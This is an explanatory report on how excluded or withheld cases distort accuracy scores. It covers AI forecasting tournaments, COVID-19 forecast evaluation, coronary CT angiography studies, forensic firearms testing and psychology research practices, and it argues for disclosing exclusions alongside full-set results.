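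In the Spring 2026 tournament, two bots had average scores that would have put them in the top five, but they finished much lower because Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their scores. winstonBot answered 137 of the 297 questions and finished 21st, while futuresearch answered 51 and finished 41st. Metaculus explains that either may have been lucky on its few questions, and that ranking by the sum encourages bots to answer more of them, which makes the results more certain. We can't tell from this ranking whether either bot was lucky or good.

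A similar thing happened on the 99 questions that the bots shared with ten professional forecasters. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered 71 of them, averaged 23.16, which was the fifth highest among the 20 entrants that Metaculus lists and higher than six of the ten professionals. Counting zero for the other 28 questions reduces its average to 16.6, and it ranked 15th.

Metaculus bases its headline comparison between bots and professionals on the median forecasts of a team of ten bots and a team of ten professionals on each yes-or-no question that both teams faced. If a bot misses a question, the median comes from the other bots. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were on the team.

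### A lead of 0.26 points

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team finished the latest tournament 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in Spring 2026. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 6 points in either direction.

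A very small exclusion could reverse this order. If the summer comparison had 99 questions, as the spring one did, the bots' total deficit was about 26 points. Dropping a single question on which they lost by more than that would put them ahead. With two teams, the score on a question is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what happened. A loss of 26 points needs only a modest disagreement, such as 50% from the bots and 65% from the professionals.

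The ranking could reverse without anyone choosing questions dishonestly. A standard error of 3.2 over 99 questions implies that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 32 points. If an evaluator lost five questions at random, coverage would still be 95%, enough for ForecastBench's leaderboard, but the bots would come out ahead about a third of the time. High coverage therefore limits how much exclusions can change a score, but a close ranking can still reverse.

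The score here depends much more on which forecasters are included than on which questions are. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Either team could be described as "bots," but only the top ten scored close to the professionals.

### Pairwise comparison on shared cases

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had more missing forecasts than either leaderboard. It collected weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States from dozens of research teams, which joined at different times and didn't all cover every place. Deaths were also much harder to predict in some weeks than in others. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) therefore compared the models in pairs.

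They scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which grades a forecast given as a set of ranges. Lower scores are better. To compare models, they used the scoringutils method described earlier, taking the geometric mean of each model's score ratios on shared forecasts and dividing it by the same figure for a simple baseline model. A result below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

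In this invented example with three models, model B submits nothing during surges.

| | Mean score, 50 quiet weeks | Mean score, 50 surge weeks | Mean of submitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Model A | 8 | 32 | 20 |
| Model B | 9 | None | 9 |

B looks more than twice as good as A in the last column, but only because it skipped the hard weeks. The pairwise method compares A with the baseline on all 100 weeks, for a ratio of 20/25, or 0.80. On the quiet weeks alone, it compares B with the baseline (9/10, or 0.90) and A with B (8/9, or 0.89).

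Each geometric mean also includes the model's ratio to itself, which is 1. The results are

$$\theta_A = (1 \times 0.889 \times 0.80)^{1/3} = 0.893$$

$$\theta_B = (1.125 \times 1 \times 0.90)^{1/3} = 1.004$$

$$\theta_{\text{baseline}} = (1.25 \times 1.111 \times 1)^{1/3} = 1.116$$

Dividing by the baseline's figure gives 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B, so A is correctly ahead.

The method adjusts for the difficulty of the weeks that B missed, but not for how B would have done in them. Suppose B's team ran its model during the surges but withheld the forecasts because they looked absurd, and those forecasts would have had a mean score of 60. B's mean over all 100 weeks would then have been 34.5, which is 38% worse than the baseline. Its pairwise result would still be 0.90, or 10% better than the baseline. The fewer forecasts a model submits, the more its rank depends on the assumption that its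 skill relative to other models is the same in the cases it skipped.

### The same forecasts under each rule

The rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. The table uses the earlier example, in which the model beats the crowd on the 70 kept questions, 0.14 to 0.15, but loses on all 100, 0.182 to 0.165. The first two rows show skill relative to a constant forecast of 0.5, where higher is better. In the other rows, lower is better.

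| Rule | Model | Crowd | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores with coverage: kept questions | 0.44 | 0.40 | Model |
| Two scores with coverage: all questions, no skill where withheld | 0.31 | 0.34 | Crowd |
| Minimum coverage of 95%, if the model then answers everything | 0.182 | 0.165 | Crowd |
| Fallback of 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.165 | Crowd |
| Fallback to the crowd's forecast | 0.158 | 0.165 | Model |
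| Pairwise ratio on shared questions | 0.93 | 1.07 | Model |

The model beats the crowd under the pairwise rule because the 30 withheld questions don't count. It also wins when the crowd's forecasts replace the withheld ones, because the two tie on those questions and the model keeps its lead on the other 70. That result is useful to someone who already has the crowd's forecasts and is deciding whether to add the model's. It would mislead someone who wanted to replace the crowd, because the model would score worse overall if all 100 questions counted.

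Reporting two scores with coverage is the most informative method for a single forecaster, because it shows how accurate the forecasts are and how often the forecaster made one. It suits a weather service, which has good reasons to say that it doesn't know. A ranking needs a single number, so the effect of withholding a forecast depends on the fallback value that replaces it. A constant 0.5 penalizes withholding on easy questions, while a market price rewards it for most entrants, which is why ForecastBench also needs its coverage rule. Pairwise comparison is the natural choice when forecasters join late or cover different places for reasons unrelated to their skill, but it is the weakest method when they choose what to submit.

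Only a minimum coverage requirement makes forecasters submit forecasts they would rather withhold. To reach 95% coverage, the forecaster using the model in the table would have to submit at least 25 of the 30 withheld forecasts, and would presumably still withhold the five that seemed least reliable.

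## Unreported exclusions in medicine, forensic science and psychology, and the ethics of disclosure

Doctors, forensic examiners and psychologists also have to decide what to do with cases that give no clear result, and researchers in all three fields have studied how much these decisions matter. Medical tests look more accurate when studies leave out unreadable results. In one test of firearms examiners, the error rate on the same bullets was 0.7%, 2% or 66%, depending on how "inconclusive" answers were counted. Psychologists have proposed that researchers report results with and without the excluded cases, but journals have found it hard to get authors to disclose what they left out.

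### Unreadable heart scans

Coronary CT angiography is an X-ray scan that doctors use to look for narrowing in the arteries that supply the heart. It avoids the standard procedure, which requires threading a catheter to the heart. Some scans are unreadable because the heart moved or calcium deposits obscured the artery. To measure the scan's accuracy, researchers give patients both tests and treat the catheter result as correct. Sensitivity is the share of patients with disease whose scan is positive, and specificity is the share of patients without disease whose scan is negative.

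The usual results table has rows only for positive and negative scans. A three-by-two table adds a third row for unreadable scans, as in this invented example.

| Scan result | Patients with disease | Patients without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 |
| Negative | 2 | 70 |
| Unreadable | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Leaving out the unreadable scans gives a sensitivity of 90/92, or 98%, and a specificity of 70/80, or 88%. The "intention to diagnose" approach keeps every patient and counts every unreadable scan as wrong, which lowers sensitivity to 90% and specificity to 70%.

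*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013) compared excluding unreadable scans with counting them as wrong, using real studies. The dissertation is based on a 2012 *BMJ* paper that Schütz wrote with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, allowed a calculation both ways. Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% when unreadable scans were excluded and 92.7% when they were counted as wrong, so the share of patients with disease whom the scan missed rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. The positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive scan multiplies the odds of disease, fell from 9.1 to 4.4. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease before the scan, a positive result would raise that chance to 69% with a ratio of 9.1 and 52% with a ratio of 4.4.

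Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that counting unreadable scans as wrong makes the test look worse than it is. Leaving them out gives the right sensitivity if, among patients with the disease, the unreadable scans would have been correct as often as the readable ones, and the right specificity if the same is true among patients without the disease. This is a form of the missing-at-random condition described earlier. In simulations that met the condition, with 10% of results missing, leaving those results out gave nearly correct estimates. Counting them as wrong put sensitivity about 13% and specificity about 12% below their true values.

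The simulations show what happens when the condition holds, but they don't test whether heart scans meet it. There is reason to doubt that they do, because a scan too obscured to read would probably have been hard to classify correctly. Even when the condition holds, excluding unreadable scans can change the share of remaining patients who have the disease, and so distort the chance that a positive result is correct.

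Ma and colleagues also analysed the same 26 studies again, using several ways of counting the unreadable scans. Their estimates differ slightly from Schütz's.

| How unreadable scans count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| All as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| All as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| All as wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% |

A doctor could follow either of the rules in the middle rows. For example, a doctor who sends every patient with an unreadable scan for the catheter procedure is treating those scans as positive. This works like a fallback forecast, because the doctor can set the rule before knowing who has the disease. Nobody could follow the rule in the last row, because it would require missing the disease in every patient with an unreadable scan who has it and suspecting it in every one who doesn't. That rule instead gives a lower limit on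 accuracy. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis of data from individual patients, still used this worst case as its rule.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for heart-valve replacement, shows how useful it is to publish results both with and without the excluded cases. Of 285 vessels, 78 were unreadable. Including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, which suggests that the study counted unreadable vessels as positive. If so, the accuracy figures imply that only about 8 of the 78 were diseased. Doctors could therefore trust a negative result just as much when unreadable vessels were included, but the scan could give one for a smaller share of vessels.

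### A reporting rule that authors often ignore

The Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) are a checklist for studies of medical tests, first published in 2003 and revised in 2015. More than 300 journals endorse it, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015). Under item 15, authors should state how they handled indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, which explains the item, notes that up to 40% of results are indeterminate for some tests and encourages authors always to report how many there were and why they occurred. The item doesn't require authors to report accuracy both with and without the indeterminate results.

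The journal *Radiology* made such checklists mandatory in February 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) scored 66 of the journal's studies from 2015 and 2019 on 29 STARD items. Between those years, the median number of items reported rose from 18 to 19.5, and the share of studies with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%. But the share that explained how they handled indeterminate results fell from 28% (11 of 39) to 22% (6 of 27). *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) found that this share also fell in *European Radiology*, which began to encourage the use of STARD in 2017, from 17% (7 of 42) in 2015 to 6% (4 of 72) in 2019.

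These samples are too small to establish a decline, and some studies may have had no indeterminate results to explain. But when an author doesn't mention exclusions, readers can't tell whether there were none or they went unreported. The diagram requirement may have been easier to enforce because an editor can see at once whether a paper has one. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and their co-authors (2025) have since published a version of the checklist for AI tests, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

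### Inconclusive answers about bullets

Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports an FBI Laboratory test, often called Ames II, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons with known answers. For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive calls. For bullets from the same gun, they made 1,076 correct identifications, 41 false eliminations and 288 inconclusive calls.

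The error rate depends on what happens to the inconclusive calls.

| How inconclusive calls count | Error rate, bullets from different guns | Error rate, bullets from the same gun |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 20/2,842 = 0.70% | 41/1,405 = 2.9% |
| Left out | 20/981 = 2.0% | 41/1,117 = 3.7% |
| As errors | 1,881/2,842 = 66% | 329/1,405 = 23% |

Monson and colleagues use the method in the first row. (Their headline rate for false identifications, 0.656%, also allows for differences between examiners.) Leaving out unclear cases improved the accuracy of the heart scans, but here it nearly triples the rate of false identifications, because the published rate counts inconclusive calls as error-free. The published rate equals the error rate on definite answers multiplied by the share of comparisons that got one, or 2.0% × 35%. The Climate Prediction Center's score for all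 areas has the same form, except that it scores a withheld forecast as a random guess instead of giving it a perfect score.

Critics argue that examiners can therefore lower their error rate by answering "inconclusive" more often. *A call for open science in forensics* points out that well over 40% of the calls in Ames II were inconclusive, and that each examiner's threshold for making such a call directly affects the measured accuracy. The examiners also knew they were in a study, so they may have been more cautious than in real cases. In 2020, Dror and Scurich proposed counting an inconclusive call as an error if a panel of experts or the majority of examiners judged that the marks contained enough information for a definite answer.

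The best opposing argument is that an inconclusive call can't be false because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to reach a conclusion. Penalizing examiners for saying so would push them to guess, and a wrong guess could help convict an innocent person. Arkes and Koehler made this case in 2021, describing inconclusive calls as statements that the evidence is insufficient. Dror and Scurich's proposal also has a practical problem, because it would measure agreement between examiners rather than accuracy, and the majority can be wrong.

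In a similar dispute, Kukucka wrote that a study of handwriting examiners effectively counted inconclusive answers as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) respond in *Reply to Kukucka* that the study counts these answers neither as errors in the error rates nor as correct in the rates of correct answers. This is a fair defence if readers see both rates, which can give very different impressions of a method. In the firearms test, the error rate was 0.7%, but examiners correctly eliminated only 34% of the bullets from different guns.

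Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, review eight articles on the question and conclude that error rates alone can't settle it. They point out that a method that always answers "inconclusive" is useless but has an error rate of zero, the same as a method that is always right. They propose publishing the counts of each of the three answers for matching and non-matching items, so that readers can calculate any rate they want. The table above was possible only because Monson and colleagues published those counts.

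The full table also shows that inconclusive calls are informative. In the firearms test, examiners judged 65% of the bullets from different guns inconclusive and 20% of those from the same gun, so an inconclusive call was about 3.2 times as likely when the guns were different. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, found the same tendency in their own experiment. They argue that inconclusive results can help show a suspect's innocence and that prosecutors should disclose them to the defence. The exact ratio may not apply to real cases, because Monson and colleagues chose guns and ammunition that made the comparisons hard, and about 7% of their examiners worked under policies that restricted eliminations.

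### Undisclosed choices in psychology

Psychologists worry more about researchers choosing their exclusions after seeing the data than about cases without a clear result. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reviewed the handling of extreme responses in about 30 articles on reaction times. Some researchers dropped responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others set the limit at 150, 200 or 300. Each limit is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely justify whichever one gives the best result. Researchers studying language models have similar freedom, since the option-mass thresholds described earlier range from 0.0001 to 0.90.

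Simmons and colleagues measured how such freedom changes the false-positive rate by simulating experiments with no real effect. The usual threshold for statistical significance should produce a false positive in 5% of these experiments. The table shows how often at least one analysis was significant when a researcher could choose between several.

| What the researcher could choose | False-positive rate |
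|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures, or their average, to report | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

The simulations didn't include dropping individual participants or responses, so they don't measure the effect of filtering cases. Simmons and colleagues list this omission among the reasons the true rates may be even higher.

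They also ran a real experiment to show how much these choices can change a result. In their first account, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger after adjusting for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). Every statement in this account is true, but it omits that there were 34 students and a third song, that the researchers checked the results after about every 10 participants, and that they had asked many other questions. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

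Simmons and colleagues propose six requirements for authors. The fifth is that authors who drop observations must also report the results with those observations included. Simmons and colleagues accept that some exclusions are necessary, but they want readers to see how much a finding depends on the exclusion, and authors to feel some pressure to justify it.

Simmons and colleagues don't consider publishing the raw data a substitute for disclosure, because readers shouldn't have to run their own analyses to discover that a result depends on one choice. For example, Dominus, an outsider, could work out how much missing market forecasts affected scores on ForecastBench, but only by analyzing the benchmark's data and code in detail.

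### Did disclosure rules and preregistration change practice?

Seven years later, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) examined their article's influence. *Psychological Science* and *Social Psychological and Personality Science* had adopted similar disclosure requirements, but none of the top journals of the American Psychological Association had. In three leading journals, they found 23 empirical articles that cited their disclosure recommendations. Only 4 did so to say that the authors had disclosed all their measures, conditions and exclusions and how they chose the sample size. The most common reason for citing the recommendations was the advice to have at least 20 participants per group, which Simmons and colleagues now consider the least important. The sample is small and the measure is rough, since authors can disclose everything without citing anyone.

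By then, they had come to favour preregistration, in which researchers record their planned methods and analyses before collecting data. They argue that preregistration gives researchers more freedom to exclude cases, because nobody can suspect them of inventing the rule to improve the result. In December 2015, they launched AsPredicted, a website where researchers answer eight questions, including one about their exact rule for excluding observations, and receive a time-stamped document. More than 1,000 people used it in its first year. This shows that preregistration was catching on, but not whether researchers kept to their plans or whether false results became less common.

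Preregistration works well for forecasting when the questions are still open, because a researcher can publish the filter and forecasts with a date that shows they came before the outcomes. Tests on past events are harder to preregister, because the outcomes already exist when the researcher writes the plan. For existing data, Simmons and colleagues recommend disclosing all exclusions and showing that the result holds under many equally reasonable analyses. A forecasting study could do this by plotting the model's lead over the crowd at every exclusion threshold, instead of reporting the lead at only one.

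### How a true statement can mislead

In the invented example from the section on theory, a publication could accurately state the model's filtered score of 0.14 and the crowd's overall score of 0.144, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the model was better. They would assume the two scores cover the same questions, and that anyone who knew otherwise would have said so. Adding that the model's score covers "reliable forecasts" wouldn't help much, because the phrase sounds like routine quality control. Readers need to know the coverage and the model's score on all the questions.

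Such a statement can be misleading even if nobody meant to deceive. Simmons and colleagues think that most researchers try to be honest but interpret ambiguous choices in their own favour. Evaluators who remove forecasts that look faulty may believe they are cleaning the data, especially when the score improves. A disclosure rule helps because it no longer lets them choose which exclusions to mention. It also makes deliberate deception riskier, because an author who has to declare every exclusion can hide one only by writing something false.

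Developers can also be selective about which models they reveal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a prominent ranking of AI chatbots, and retract scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would look about two standard errors better than it was. The paper also estimates that even limited additional Arena data can improve a model's performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

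Private testing has a reasonable defence, since developers always compare versions before a release, and doing so helps them release a better model. If a leaderboard scores the chosen version again on new votes, the luck in its first score no longer counts. But new votes can't correct for a developer tuning the model to that leaderboard, which is the other problem that *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes. The defence also doesn't justify hiding how many versions a company tried.

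Researchers have other incentives to exaggerate. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) warns of a feedback loop in fields that adopt machine learning, partly because findings that don't replicate tend to be cited more than those that do. An evaluator who publishes a modest unfiltered score may therefore get less attention than a rival who publishes only a filtered one, which is a good reason to apply a disclosure rule to everyone.

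### Who bears the cost

Excluding cases from an evaluation often most affects the people whose cases were left out. In *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography*, 84 of 100 patients awaiting a new heart valve had at least one stretch of artery that the scan couldn't show clearly. A study that excluded these patients would have described only the other 16. When unreadable stretches counted as possible disease, the scan had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 11.4%, which implies that it cleared 8 of the 70 patients without disease. If doctors followed that rule, the other 62 would still have had the catheter procedure.

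In forensic science, much of the harm from unreported exclusions can fall on innocent suspects. A jury that hears about a false-identification rate of 0.7% may assume that examiners nearly always clear a gun that wasn't used in the crime. In the test by Monson and colleagues, examiners comparing bullets cleared such a gun about a third of the time. An inconclusive result gives a suspect no clear benefit, even though it is more common when the guns are different.

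Users of a forecasting system face a similar risk if the system keeps issuing the kinds of forecasts that its evaluation left out. In the invented example, someone who relied on the published score of 0.14 could receive one of the removed forecasts, which scored 0.28 on average. The user would have no way of knowing this unless the system flagged the forecast. If the system withheld the forecast, the user would have to look elsewhere but would not be misled. The system's operator chooses between these options, although the choice mainly affects the user.

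### When scoring every case also misinforms

The strongest defence of exclusion is that a score on all cases can also mislead. When Guo and colleagues' software read the wrong part of three models' replies, the average Brier score was nearly twice as high as after the fix. An evaluator who published only the first score for completeness would have blamed the models for the software's mistake. Counting every inconclusive call about a bullet as an error, which gives an error rate of 66%, would be just as misleading. Ma and colleagues raise a similar objection to counting unreadable scans as wrong.

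This defence is convincing for faulty readings, but it doesn't apply to forecasts that are merely uncertain. Evaluators also need evidence that a reading was faulty, and low option mass alone isn't enough.

The defence also does not justify leaving readers uninformed. An evaluator can exclude 20 faulty readings out of 100 and still report that there were 20, what caused them and how the model scores with a fallback forecast in their place. The number of failures is useful information. The EQUATOR Network's explanation of STARD calls the frequency of indeterminate results an important indicator of a test's feasibility. Similarly, a forecasting system that gives no usable answer to a fifth of questions has a practical problem, even if its other answers are accurate.

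### Exploratory papers and claims of beating people

How much an author should disclose depends on how readers are likely to use the result. A researcher who tries ten filters to learn whether option mass can reveal bad forecasts is exploring, and few people will act on the answer immediately. Simmons and colleagues support exploratory work as long as authors either report it as exploratory, with full disclosure, or repeat the successful analysis exactly on new data. Full disclosure here means listing all ten filters with the coverage and score of each. The researcher doesn't need to have chosen a filter in advance and can call the best one promising, but shouldn't present its score as the model's expected performance.

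Researchers who claim that a system beats human forecasters have a heavier duty to disclose exclusions, because someone may replace the humans as a result. They are also judging other people's work. If the humans answered every question and the system's score leaves out its worst answers, the comparison makes the humans look worse than they are, and the humans may not have the data to show this. The researchers should fix the exclusion rule before the outcomes are known, score everyone on the same questions, and report the result on all questions next to the filtered one. If only the filtered result favours the system, they should say so in the claim itself. Halawi and colleagues limited their claim in this way by publishing the crowd's lead on the full set together with their system's lead on selected questions.

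A third option for companies that sell a forecasting system is to advertise its accuracy only on the questions it answers. This is fair if the product withholds its other forecasts and the company states what share of questions the system answers. The threshold for answering must also be the same in testing as in the product, since a stricter one in testing would make the product look more accurate than it is. A similar issue arises in forensic science when examiners adjust their decision threshold to the circumstances of a case. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues against the practice, partly because it puts innocent suspects at greater risk, but adds that examiners who do it anyway should disclose it, so that people who rely on their reports can judge the risk of error.
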